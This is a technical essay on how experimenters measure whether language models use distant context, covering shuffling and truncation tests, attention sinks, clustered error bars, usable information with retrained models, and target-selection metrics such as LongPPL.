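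Doing the arithmetic in nats is safer because differences in perplexity depend on the starting level. Here, 0.02 nats comes to 0.41 points of perplexity for order but 0.44 for interference. The choice of unit can affect a conclusion. In Barenholtz's results, the benefit of order fell with distance $d$ roughly as $1/d^{1.04}$ in perplexity and somewhat faster, as $1/d^{1.18}$, in nats.

An experimenter who ran only the shuffled and unrelated conditions would find a gap of 0.08 nats and might attribute all of it to word identity, even though a quarter of it comes from interference.

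These measurements assume that each operation harms predictions only by removing information. Shuffled text is also unfamiliar to the model, so the 0.02 nats for order is an upper limit, as in the 2018 experiment. Retraining the model on shuffled text can show how much of that figure comes from losing word order. Truncation can also disturb a model. One sign is a lower loss when the removed text is replaced with unrelated text than when it is just deleted. Unrelated text contains almost no useful information, so if adding it helps, the shortened input itself was probably raising the loss.

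### A current example

Wald (2026), in *Learning from Context*, used truncation and shuffling together to test whether the early part of a machine-generated sentence helped predict the later part, as it does in human writing. The texts came from jump-diffusion models, which start from noise and refine all the words of a passage together, with occasional jumps to a definite word. Wald used an older language model, GPT-2-large, to make the predictions.

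The test kept the last 4, 8 or 16 tokens before each target and altered the rest of the sentence. Wald illustrates this with "The chef mixed the dough and put it in the oven", where the target is "oven" and the four recent words are "put it in the". If the reader gives "oven" a probability of 20% with the full context, 5% with only the recent words and 10% with the older words shuffled, then removing the older words raises the loss on "oven" by ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39 nats, and shuffling them raises it by ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.69 nats.

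The gains were measured with four recent tokens kept. The two generators differ in whether the model could see the noisy version of a word while predicting it.

| Text | Full minus truncated (nats) | Full minus shuffled (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 5.77 | 0.75 |
| Generator that could not see the word's noisy version | 4.70 | 0.15 |
| Generator that could | 3.35 | −0.09 |

The shuffling column makes sense, since order helps a lot in real text, a little in the better generator's text and not at all in the worse generator's. With 16 recent tokens kept, the gain from order in real text fell to 0.17 nats.

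The gains in the truncation column are harder to believe. A gain of 5.77 nats means the older words made the target about 320 times more probable. Even with 16 recent tokens, the gain was 4.83 nats, whereas the 2018 LSTM lost only about 0.22 nats when limited to 13. The gain also exceeded 3 nats on the worse generator's text, though two AI judges found none of its passages clear and consistent enough to accept. Wald warns that truncation gains can reflect how the input was cut and the position numbers of the remaining tokens, and relies on the shuffled comparison, which keeps the length and the first word.

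### Positions and first tokens

Cutting a context only from the far end keeps the remaining tokens the same distance apart, whereas deleting words from the middle moves the older words closer to the target. Preserving these distances is enough for the many current models that encode the relative distance between tokens. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each absolute position, so an experimenter also has to decide whether to renumber the shortened text from position zero. Wald kept the original numbers, so the model received inputs that began partway through its position range, which does not happen in its ordinary training. Renumbering avoids this but gives the target a different position in each condition.

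Truncation also removes the first tokens, which receive surplus attention in many transformers. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) measured how much this can hurt predictions. They ran Llama-2-13B through a book of 65,000 tokens while storing the keys and values of only the latest 1,024, and perplexity was 5,158. When they stored the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 instead, it was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so almost none of the 6.9-nat difference in loss per token between the first two results came from the content of the original tokens.

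The damage varies greatly between models. In a similar test, dropping the first tokens raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 9.59 to 3,360 but that of Pythia-12B only from 12.09 to 21.62. If a comparison of how far back these two models use context dropped the first tokens, it would mostly measure their attention sinks.

Xiao and colleagues avoided the collapse by keeping the stored keys and values of the first four tokens. Running the model afresh on the shortened text, their slower baseline, also avoids it, because whichever token now comes first can act as the sink. This works only if the model learned to use any first token as the sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without a fixed marker at the start of every input. Removing the marker from a model trained with it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.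 For a model trained without it, the marker made almost no difference, with losses of 2.69 and 2.70.

The experimenter should keep the start marker in place in every condition, even when changing only one word. When Barbero and colleagues replaced "greatest" with "best" in an input to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model's activations if the marker was missing.

Some newer models may not need this precaution. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes designs in which a gate lets an attention head output nothing, so the head does not need to direct its attention to any particular token. An easy way to check a particular model is to remove only the first four tokens and see whether the loss jumps.

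### Padding and pieces of words

Padding tokens can fill the space left by deleted words, but a model that never saw padding in training may react to the padding itself. O'Connor and Andreas put the padding at the beginning of the context so that the remaining words stayed next to the recent text. For the experiments in which they altered text only at test time, they trained a model on inputs with some early text replaced by padding. For a ready-made model that can't be retrained, unrelated text is usually a better filler.

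Shuffling has a different problem, because tokens are often pieces of words. The Routing Transformer splits "Trocadero" into "Tro", "cade" and "ro". Shuffling tokens breaks up such words, so the test no longer separates the effect of word order from the effect of word identity. O'Connor and Andreas gave their models subword tokens but shuffled whole words, and Wald also kept the pieces of each word together.

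Barenholtz shuffled tokens, which can break words apart, so part of the measured benefit of order may come from keeping words intact. Sun and colleagues also shuffled tokens, and one of their results suggests that breaking words apart matters. For targets that continued a split word, shuffling the distant tokens hurt prediction slightly more than replacing them with text from another book, even though shuffling keeps all the original tokens. Loose word fragments may be more misleading than ordinary unrelated text.

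### Error bars

The difference between conditions should be calculated separately for each target and then averaged. If the invented example has 10,000 targets per condition and the loss varies across targets with a standard deviation of 3 nats, using different targets for the original and shuffled conditions would give the difference a standard error of 0.042 nats, about twice the effect of 0.02. With the same targets, most of the variation cancels, because a hard word is hard in both conditions. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, the standard error falls to 0.003.

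That figure is still too small, because targets from the same document are not independent. They share a topic, an author and often the same altered text. A standard error that allows for this adds up the deviations within each document before squaring them:

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{d}\Big(\sum_{i\in d}(\Delta_i-\bar\Delta)\Big)^2},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference for target $i$, $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference, $d$ runs over the documents and $N$ is the number of targets. If the 10,000 targets come from 100 documents of 100 targets each, and the differences within a document have a correlation of just 0.05, the standard error rises from 0.003 to 0.0073. The 95% interval for the effect of order is then 0.006 to 0.034 nats.

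The correction can be larger. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. A bootstrap also accounts for clustering, without a formula, by repeatedly drawing whole documents at random with replacement and recalculating the average difference. Wald resampled 1,000 times for each gain, and warned that the intervals comparing generators were not adjusted for the number of comparisons.

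Error bars can also show variation between training runs. Those on Khandelwal and colleagues' curves show the spread across three runs, so they indicate how much the results might change if the model were retrained, but not if it were tested on other documents.

To claim that distant order does not matter, the experimenter should decide in advance how small an effect is negligible, say 0.01 nats, and check that the whole interval lies within that margin of zero. An interval that merely includes zero is not enough, because in a small test it can include zero even when order matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests like this to compare versions of a model. It also uses a null test on two samples from the same model, which should show no difference.

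### The cost of running the test

Giving every target its own altered context takes many passes through the model. Sun and colleagues needed about 1.3 seconds for one pass over 8,000 tokens on one graphics processor. They estimated that testing the roughly 3 million tokens in their books would take 104 hours at ten targets per pass. At one target per pass, it would have taken about six weeks. They instead tested 220,000 targets in 22,000 passes, which comes to about 8 hours per condition, or about 40 hours for an operation they repeated five times.

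O'Connor and Andreas used a much cheaper method. They altered the first $\ell$ tokens of a sequence, left the rest alone and scored many of the later tokens in the same pass:

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{i=\ell+m+1}^{\ell+n}\ln P\big(x_i\mid f(x_1,\dots,x_\ell),\,x_{\ell+1},\dots,x_{i-1}\big).$$

Here $f$ is the operation, and the scored tokens have between $m$ and $n-1$ unaltered tokens before them. With $\ell=512$, one pass scored 512 targets. The distance to the altered text varies by target, so O'Connor and Andreas reported the first 256 targets separately from the last 256. Each result averages over a range of distances, which is good enough for comparing operations but too coarse for finding the distance at which an effect disappears.

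With any method, extra passes narrow the interval more when they are run on new documents than on more targets from the same ones. In the invented example, ten times as many targets per document would narrow the interval by only about 7%, while ten times as many documents would narrow it by more than two thirds. Sun and colleagues' 220,000 targets came from only 49 books.

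## Separating lost information from unfamiliar input

A language model trained on ordinary text has probably never seen several hundred shuffled words followed by a normal sentence. If its loss rises on such an input, the shuffle may have removed information the model was using, and the unfamiliar input may also have disturbed the model in ways unrelated to word order. When an experimenter alters text only at test time, the rise in loss combines both effects.

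*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) raises the same objection to methods that explain a prediction by removing parts of the input. The resulting inputs contain elements absent from the model's training data, such as mask tokens. Training on these inputs would make them familiar, but then "we would be talking about a different model" from the one being explained.

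### What a test-time result can show

Khandelwal and colleagues called the mismatch "a necessary part of experiment design" and treated each rise in loss as an upper bound. An upper bound is most informative when it is close to zero. Shuffling words more than 50 tokens back did not raise the LSTM's loss, even though the input was unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity can't account for that result. A large rise, such as the one from dropping all content words, is harder to interpret because an unknown part of it comes from the unfamiliar input.

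An experiment by Chelba and colleagues suggests that this part can be large. They trained an LSTM to start from an empty state, read 12 words and predict the thirteenth. Its perplexity on the Penn Treebank was 91, which is 8% (0.08 nats) higher than the 84 of an LSTM that carried its state through the whole text. When Khandelwal and colleagues limited an ordinarily trained LSTM to 13 tokens of context, its perplexity rose by 25% (0.22 nats). If the two experiments were otherwise alike, almost two thirds of the 0.22 nats would disappear once the model had learned to use short contexts.

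The 2018 LSTM was a much better model, with a test perplexity of 56.89, and may have made more use of distant words. The error signal also covered all 12 words for every prediction in the short-context LSTM, but stopped at the edges of 35-word segments in Chelba and colleagues' full-context LSTM, so that model learned little from the first words of each segment. Khandelwal and colleagues attributed the gap between 8% and 25% to both the restricted training context and the different error signal, without separating their effects.

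Chelba and colleagues' conclusion that an LSTM's memory is about 9 to 13 words long and the estimate of an effective context size of 200 tokens can both be right. Twelve words are nearly enough for an LSTM trained with only twelve words of context, while an LSTM trained on running text comes to depend on many more. On their other dataset, the short-context LSTM matched the full one, with a perplexity of 49 for each, but this doesn't help settle the question. The sentences in that dataset are in random order, so text before the current sentence is of little use to any model.

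### Usable information

O'Connor and Andreas based a measurement on retraining. They wanted to separate the effect of lost information from that of unfamiliar input, because a model might get no information from distant text and still do worse when the structure of that text changes.

They start with an example about passwords. Suppose a text gives a user's password in hashed form, scrambled by a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and then continues "The user's password is". The hash is extremely informative by Shannon's standard measure of information, since very few passwords would produce it and a reader with unlimited computing power could find them by trying every possible password. But no practical language model could use the hash to predict the password.

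Usable information, which Yilun Xu and colleagues defined in 2020, takes this limit into account. For a class of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, the usable information that a context $X$ holds about a target $Y$ is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=\inf_{p_1\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p_1(Y)\big]-\inf_{p_2\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p_2(Y\mid X)\big].$$

The first term is the lowest loss any predictor in the class can reach without the context, and the second is the lowest loss any predictor in the class can reach with it. The difference can't be negative, because a predictor that receives the context can ignore it. To estimate the difference, an experimenter trains one model without the context and another with it, then compares their losses on held-out text.

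The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the model was trained. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that a trained large language model is not guaranteed to be the best its model class allows.

O'Connor and Andreas then measured how much of the usable information an alteration removes. They needed three losses, each from a model trained for its own condition: $L_{\text{full}}$ with the original far text, $L_{\text{none}}$ without it, and $L_f$ with the far text altered by the operation $f$. The share removed, which they call the ablated information, is

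$$\mathcal{A}(f)=\frac{L_f-L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}}-L_{\text{full}}}.$$

A share of 0 means that a model trained on the altered text predicts as well as one trained on the original, and a share of 1 means that the altered text doesn't improve predictions at all.

### One model for each alteration

O'Connor and Andreas trained all the models from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of 103 million words of Wikipedia, using the GPT-2 architecture with default settings. They trained the model without far text on stretches of 512 tokens, and the model with full information on the same stretches preceded by another 512 unaltered tokens. For each alteration, they trained a further model on 512 altered tokens, followed by a separator token and 512 ordinary ones. Its training included altered text from the first step, so the format was not new to it at test time.

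They trained each model from two random starting points and averaged the held-out losses. The whole project took about 100 training runs.

Mid-range targets are the first 256 after the altered text, and long-range targets are the next 256. The table shows the share of usable information that each alteration removed.

| Alteration of the far text | Mid-range | Long-range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
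| Shuffle groups of three words across the whole span | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle groups of three words within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle the words inside each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace with earlier text from the same document | 55% | 69% |
| Keep only named entities and quantities | 39% | 31% |

Shuffling all the words within each sentence removed 55% in the long range. Keeping only nouns removed 20% in the mid-range, and keeping only nouns and verbs removed 13%.

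The order of the sentences hardly mattered, but the order of words inside them did, even several hundred tokens back. Shuffling groups of three words across the whole span removed 50% of the long-range context's value, compared with 84% for shuffling single words. One likely reason is that keeping neighbouring words together preserves names and set phrases.

Replacing distant context with earlier text tested whether distant context helps mainly by indicating the document's topic. The earlier text usually shares the original's topic but provided less than half the benefit, so topic alone doesn't explain it. Names alone don't explain it either, since keeping only named entities and quantities still lost about a third of the benefit.

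In the long-range column, a model given the right words in random order surprisingly lost more (84%) than a model given the wrong passage on the right topic (69%). For this class of models, intact sentences on roughly the right subject were more useful than the relevant words out of order.

### Checking the "less than 15%"

People who cite the work often rely on its abstract, which says that several destructive changes, such as scrambling the words inside each sentence or keeping only the nouns, cost under 15% of the usable information in both ranges. The detailed results don't support that as a general statement. Shuffling the words inside groups of three removed 14% in the mid-range but 41% in the long range, and shuffling whole sentences removed 14% in the long range but 17% in the mid-range. None of the changes to word order stayed below 15% in both. Keeping only nouns removed nothing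 in the long range but 20% in the mid-range. The long-range results count against citing the 15% figure as evidence that distant word order is unimportant.

The percentages also need converting back into nats. O'Connor and Andreas report that extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowers perplexity by about 4%, which is about 0.04 nats. If the far text is worth 0.04 nats, removing 15% of its value costs

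$$0.15\times 0.04=0.006\ \text{nats},$$

or 0.6% in perplexity. Removing 84% costs 0.034 nats, or 3.4%. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any noise in training: if $L_f$ came out 0.004 nats higher from a different random start, the share removed would rise by ten percentage points. The difference between 14% and 17% for shuffled sentences should therefore not carry much weight, while the difference between 14% and 84% can.

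The percentages in the two columns are also shares of different amounts. Mid-range targets are predicted from less ordinary text, so the far text presumably helps more there, and 41% of that benefit could be as many nats as 84% of the benefit in the long range.

### Why deleting words improved the predictions

The oddest result came from deleting the function words. In the long range, a model trained and tested with only the content words of the far text had a lower held-out loss than the model with the full text. Keeping only the nouns also lowered the loss. The measured share of information removed was negative in both cases. The definition rules this out, because a model with the full text could learn to ignore the function words.

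O'Connor and Andreas found the effect in repeated training runs, so a lucky start probably didn't cause it. They suspected overfitting. Their model's perplexity was about 11% higher on the validation text than on the training text, so it had learned some details of its training articles that didn't carry over to new ones. Function words add more such details for a model to memorise but carry little information about the subject. Deleting them may have helped more by reducing overfitting than it hurt by removing information.

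They then filled the space left by the deleted words with nouns and verbs from even farther back. If content words were simply a better form of context, more of them should help. Usable information rose by 0.2% in the mid-range and fell by 0.6% in the long range. They consider this consistent with overfitting, because adding information back also adds material to overfit. The test is weak, though, since words from more than 1,000 tokens back might have contributed almost nothing anyway.

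Another possibility is that the deletion did some of the model's processing for it. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) points out that processing an input can increase its usable information, though not its Shannon information. Decrypting a message does this, for example. But picking out the nouns is much easier than decryption, and a transformer can use attention to give function words little weight, so overfitting seems the better explanation.

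Later work makes the overfitting explanation more plausible still. In *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) split a model's loss into two parts. One is the loss of an ideal predictor, which falls as the context grows. The other is the trained model's distance from that ideal, which grows with the context because the function to be learned becomes more complicated. They trained small GPT-2-style models on 200 to 750 million tokens of web text and found that the best context length increased with the amount of data. Beyond that length, even relevant context raised the validation loss. WikiText-103 is smaller than the smallest of their training sets, so a model trained on it with 1,024 tokens of context could easily have been past its best length. Repeating the content-word experiment with ten times as much text would test this directly. If overfitting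 is the cause, the advantage of deleting function words should shrink or vanish.

### Where retraining and test-time changes disagree

O'Connor and Andreas also ran several of the same alterations at test time only. The results broadly agreed with those from retraining for shuffled groups of three words, but not for deleted words. Deleting whole classes of words at test time raised the loss considerably, even for deletions that had not raised the loss of a retrained model.

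With ideal training, the losses on a given alteration would always come in the same order:

$$L_{\text{original}}\;\le\;L_{\text{altered, retrained}}\;\le\;L_{\text{altered, test time only}}.$$

The first inequality holds because a model with the original text can learn to ignore whatever the alteration destroys. The second holds because retraining on altered text could have found the ordinary model itself. The ordinary model's gain from the altered feature is therefore at least the rise after retraining and at most the rise at test time. Real training can violate these inequalities slightly, as it did with the content words.

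This makes the 2018 shuffling result stronger evidence than it might seem. Shuffling distant words did not worsen the ordinary LSTM's predictions, so an LSTM retrained on text with its distant words shuffled should do about as well as the original. A different way of training an LSTM might still teach it to use distant word order.

Unfamiliar input explains only part of the gap between the minimum and the maximum. Suppose every story in a collection names its captain twice, once in a sentence and once in a crew list. A model trained on these stories might learn to take the name only from the sentence. Deleting the sentence at test time would then raise the loss because the model relied on it. A model retrained without the sentence would learn to read the crew list and do just as well. So retraining can show that the sentence is replaceable even when the test-time deletion shows that the original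 model depended on it.

Which method to use therefore depends on the claim. The test-time result is the relevant one for stripping function words from old messages before sending them to an existing model, because that model hasn't been retrained on stripped text. Someone designing a new model that stores old text in compressed form needs the retrained result, which indicates what the compression can safely discard. A claim that "transformers don't use" some feature of distant text also requires retraining, and holds only for the model size and amount of data tested.

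### Making altered text familiar to larger models

A hundred training runs are feasible for models the size of the original GPT-2, but not for models with billions of parameters. Barenholtz tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on shuffled text without retraining them, so the distribution-shift objection applies to those results as it did to the 2018 results.

A remedy that takes less compute is to fine-tune an existing model on randomly damaged inputs and then run the test on the fine-tuned model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) did this on classification tasks with RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words. When every token of the input is masked, a model can do no better than always predict the most common class. A RoBERTa fine-tuned in the usual way scored below this baseline. Missing information can't explain a score that low, so part of the drop must have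 come from the unfamiliar input. After fine-tuning on a mixture of masked and intact inputs, the model matched the baseline with every token masked and lost no accuracy on intact inputs, although training was unstable on a few tasks.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) adds the restriction that the test should never remove more of the input than the fine-tuning did. For a context-perturbation test, this would mean fine-tuning on texts with shuffled far spans of various lengths, then testing only within that range of lengths. The experimenter should also check that the loss on unaltered text is the same before and after fine-tuning, because if fine-tuning has changed the model's general behaviour, the test results are poor evidence about the original model.

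Positions can also be unfamiliar, even when the words are in their original order. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Shuffle the Context*, using models with rotary position embeddings (RoPE). RoPE rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on a token's position, so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. The researchers left the text unchanged but added a random number to all positions after a random point, which created a gap in the position numbers. They trained the model to make the same predictions with and without the gap.

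They trained Llama-3-8B in this way on texts of 64,000 tokens and then tested it with normal positions. It averaged 69.3 on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, compared with 57.3 after standard training on the same texts. On one of the harder retrieval tasks, accuracy rose from 31% to 82.6%. The gain for Qwen-3-4B was much smaller, from 67.0 to 68.1 at 256,000 tokens. Giving the standard method the same computing time did not close the gap for either model.

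Further training can thus remove part of a model's sensitivity to position. A test that deletes text from the middle of a context, or leaves a gap in the numbering, will partly measure that sensitivity. However, not every disturbance helps when used in training. In a shorter comparison, standard training scored 47.9 and the gap method 59.2, while permuting large blocks of positions scored 46.2 and removing position information from the second copy scored 29.5. Li and colleagues never altered the words, so their results don't measure usable information in the sense of O'Connor and Andreas.

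Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) found in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* that how strongly a model relies on its context also depends on what it was trained on. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law and psychology, always with eight documents before the question. Some models were trained only with documents from the question's own field, and others only with documents from different fields. When tested without documents, the models trained with relevant documents were less accurate than the others.

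This deficit could have come from the change in format, since a model that had learned to read answers off eight documents might not apply its own knowledge when they were missing. The researchers therefore put eight irrelevant documents in front of each test question, which restored the familiar layout without helping with the answer. The accuracy of the models trained on relevant documents stayed within half a percentage point of what it was with no documents, and was 3.7 to 7.5 points below that of the models trained on irrelevant ones. A third group, trained on four relevant and four irrelevant documents, also scored below the models trained on irrelevant ones, by 3.1 points on average, even though it had seen irrelevant documents in training. The deficit therefore reflects how the models had learned to answer, and not just an unfamiliar input.

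Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters from scratch on books, with windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens. On evaluation texts given without extra context, the loss fell as the training window grew to about 8,000 tokens, then rose. As a control, they retrained the two smallest models on windows of the same lengths stitched together from unrelated 512-token pieces. The loss then stayed within 0.07 nats across window lengths, so window length alone did not explain the earlier fall and rise. They describe 0.07 nats as well inside the variation between random starts, yet it is more than the entire 0.04 nats that O'Connor and Andreas divided into shares. The two experiments used different models and texts, so the noise may differ, but anyone who repeats the retraining method should use more than two random starts per condition.

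## Choosing which predictions to score

Even a well-built test can miss the effect of distant text if it averages the loss over targets that mostly don't need that text. In the 2018 LSTM experiment, context more than 50 tokens back helped with rare words but made no difference to common ones, which make up most of any text. The average loss over both can barely change even when a few predictions depend heavily on text thousands of tokens earlier.

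### Why the average gain is small

Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved that context more than $L$ tokens back lowers the average loss of an ideal predictor, one that knows the true probability of every continuation, by at most $I/L$ when $I$ is finite. Here $I$ is the mutual information between past and future, which is the total amount, in nats, by which seeing everything before a given point lowers the ideal predictor's loss on everything after it.

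To derive this, let $g_t$ be the ideal predictor's gain on token $x_t$ from the text more than $L$ tokens back, when it already has the last $L$ tokens:

$$g_t=I(x_{<t-L};\,x_t\mid x_{t-L},\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Now take a block of $L$ tokens that starts at position $\tau$. The chain rule for mutual information splits what the past reveals about the block into one term per token:

$$I\;\ge\;\sum_{t=\tau}^{\tau+L-1} I(x_{<\tau};\,x_t\mid x_\tau,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

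The left side is at least as large because the block is only part of the future. Each term on the right measures how much all the text before the block helps with $x_t$. The gain $g_t$ counts only the part of this help that comes from text more than $L$ tokens back, after the nearer text has contributed its share, so it can't be larger than the term. The gains over the block therefore add up to at most $I$, and dividing by $L$ gives

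$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=\tau}^{\tau+L-1} g_t\;\le\;\frac{I}{L}.$$

Suppose $I$ is 20 nats and $L$ is 2,000 tokens. The average gain per token from everything more than 2,000 tokens back is then at most 20/2,000 = 0.01 nats, or about 1% in perplexity. Individual tokens can still gain much more. For example, five names among the 2,000 tokens could each gain 4 nats, making them about 55 times more probable, while the other 1,995 tokens gain nothing.

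The average is limited because a surprising token brings distant information into the recent context. If a predictor with a short memory fails to expect "Ruiz", the name is then in its recent context, so predicting the next few mentions no longer requires the early passage.

The bound does not reflect how far back the dependency reaches. Consider a sequence that repeats one random string of a million bits forever. Every bit matches the one a million positions earlier, but the past provides only the current position in the string, so $I$ is at most ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. A predictor that has stored the string can usually identify the current position from the last few dozen bits.

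The bound is useful only if $I$ is finite and fairly small. In an endless text that keeps introducing new facts and eventually returns to each, the past could share unlimited information with the future. Even a finite $I$ of 20,000 nats would allow an average gain of 10 nats at $L$ = 2,000, which rules out almost nothing. The figure of 20 is an illustration, not an estimate for English. The bound holds only for an ideal predictor, and a trained model's loss can rise by more than $I/L$ if the shortened input disrupts its predictions.

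Sharan and colleagues took their result as a warning about judging language models by average performance, since a predictor with no long-range memory can do well on that metric. They suggested scoring only chosen positions, as a question-answering test does, or giving more weight to uncommon words.

### A plateau at 2,000 tokens, with exceptions

Sun and colleagues found both the flat average and the exceptions in 2021. They used PG-19, a collection of about 29,000 Project Gutenberg books. The Routing Transformer they tested has 490 million parameters and 22 layers. Nearly all its layers use only local attention, but some heads in the top two layers group similar queries and keys into clusters and attend within each cluster, however far apart its members are in the input. For comparison, they replaced these heads with local ones that attend to the previous 256 tokens. Information in this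 local version can still travel about 5,000 tokens by passing through several layers.

Averaged over 220,000 targets, the Routing Transformer's perplexity stopped falling at about 2,000 tokens of context, and the local version's began to flatten at about 1,000. The gap between their perplexities was roughly the same at every context length, so most of the Routing Transformer's advantage came from better use of nearby text.

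Some groups of targets did benefit from more than 2,000 tokens.

| Targets | Number | Routing Transformer's perplexity beyond 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All | 220,000 | No visible change |
| Infrequent tokens | about 20,000 | Fell from about 1,200 to 1,180 at 5,000 tokens, then rose back to 1,200 |
| Later pieces of split words | 5,100 | Fell until about 5,000 tokens |
| Words last seen more than 2,000 tokens back | 22,000 | Fell steadily up to 8,000 tokens |
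| Words not seen earlier in the input | 36,000 | Fell until about 5,000 tokens |

Infrequent tokens are those outside the most common 10% of the vocabulary. The fall in their perplexity from 1,200 to 1,180 is a fall in loss of 0.017 nats per token. Because these tokens make up 9% of the targets, this lowers the average loss over all targets by 0.0015 nats, which would be too small to see on a plot of that average.

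The benefit of longer context also depended on the type of book. Sun and colleagues labelled each of their 49 books as fiction or non-fiction, and as continuous or discontinuous, such as a magazine or a collection of stories. For fiction and for continuous books, perplexity kept falling until the context reached about 5,000 tokens. However, 25 of the books were both non-fiction and discontinuous, so the overall average was heavily weighted toward texts in which distant context did little to improve predictions.

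Altering the distant text had the same pattern. When Sun and colleagues shuffled or replaced up to 6,000 tokens and left the last 2,000 intact, overall perplexity hardly changed, and shuffling even lowered it slightly. But for words last seen more than 2,000 tokens back, perplexity rose to 172 after shuffling and 174 after replacement. Deleting the earlier occurrences of these words also hurt predictions more than deleting random tokens did, so the model had retained some information about which words had occurred. Deleting a word's distant occurrences had no effect when the word also occurred within the last 2,000 tokens.

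The largest reported effect was on a single token, the "V" of "Chapter V" in the novel *Keith of the Border*. The previous heading, "Chapter IV", was 2,300 tokens earlier. Changing it to "Chapter V" raised the loss on the target by more than 10 nats, making the correct numeral over 20,000 times less probable. Averaged over 220,000 targets, a 10-nat change on one token adds less than 0.0001 nats to the loss.

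The model did poorly when a task required predicting more than single words. For example, the planted copies didn't help when they were more than 2,000 tokens back. Sun and colleagues also gave it 7,000 multiple-choice questions, each with the true next 128 tokens and five other passages from the same book, and counted an answer as correct if the true passage had the lowest perplexity. Extending the context beyond 2,000 tokens didn't improve accuracy, and the local version did about as well. In an example from Arthur Conan Doyle's *Beyond the City*, the true passage had a perplexity of 74.4, higher than all five wrong ones, which ranged from 33.5 to 71.7.

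Part of this failure may come from the scoring, because some passages are easier to predict than others regardless of the preceding text. Subtracting from each passage's score the loss it has without that text would correct for this.

Sun and colleagues concluded that the model rarely used distant text, and mostly in superficial ways. The plateau alone is weak evidence for this, since with $I$ = 20 even an ideal predictor would gain at most 1% in perplexity from text beyond 2,000 tokens. The copying failure is much stronger evidence, because the distant text contained the exact answer. These results come from a 2021 model that could access distant text directly in only two of its layers, so they are weak evidence about larger models with full attention.

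### Selecting targets by their gain from long context

A more general way to find context-dependent targets is to compute the loss on every token twice, once with long context and once with short, and keep the tokens whose two losses differ greatly. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) based their LongPPL measure on this idea in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*

LongEval is a retrieval test whose answers consist of a stock phrase and a number from earlier in the prompt. As the prompt grew from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, the accuracy of the model CLEX-7B fell from 82% to 24%. Its perplexity on the number rose from 1.31 to 2.59, but its perplexity on the rest of the answer barely changed, from 2.22 to 2.24. Averaging perplexity over the whole answer would have hidden much of the failure.

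Ordinary text has no marked answers, so LongPPL uses a separate reference model to select the targets. With $\ell_{\text{full}}$ as the reference model's loss with the full context and $\ell_{\text{short}}$ as its loss with about the last 4,096 tokens, LongPPL keeps a target if

$$\ell_{\text{short}}-\ell_{\text{full}}>2\quad\text{and}\quad \ell_{\text{full}}<2.$$

The first condition requires the distant text to make the target at least 7.4 times more probable. The second requires the target to have a probability of at least 13.5% with the full context, which removes tokens that remain hard to predict. "Ruiz" would qualify, since the early passage raised its probability from 5% to 80%, a factor of 16 (2.77 nats). The model under test then receives the full context, and LongPPL is its perplexity on only the selected targets.

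Fang and colleagues calculated LongPPL for nine models on 50 US government reports of up to 32,000 tokens. They compared the results with the models' scores on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks. Lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so a good measure should have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.96 for LongPPL and −0.11 for ordinary perplexity. On two other benchmarks, the correlations were −0.86 and −0.84 for LongPPL, and 0.31 and 0.33 for ordinary perplexity. Without the second condition, LongPPL's correlation nearly disappeared. Nine models is a small sample, but the difference between LongPPL and ordinary perplexity is large.

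*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) applied the same rule to 10,000 government reports and selected only 1.42% of the tokens. For another 25.2%, the reference model predicted the token fairly well with the full context but slightly better with only the recent text. Each document had between 6 and 7,127 selected tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that documents with fewer than 10 selected tokens gave unstable results and left them out. Excluding them is reasonable, but the score then covers only documents in which distant text clearly matters.

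*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) seems to contradict the idea that only a few tokens benefit. It repeatedly doubled the context of three models, starting from 2,000 tokens. In almost all settings the loss fell for more than 40% of tokens, and it always fell for more tokens than it rose for. The paper concluded that the overall improvement came from a large number of tokens. But counting improved tokens ignores how much each one improved. If changing the context only moved the loss slightly up or down at random, the loss would still fall for about half the tokens. Sorting the tokens by gain and plotting how much of the total gain comes from the top 1%, 5% and 10% would show whether a few tokens account for most of it.

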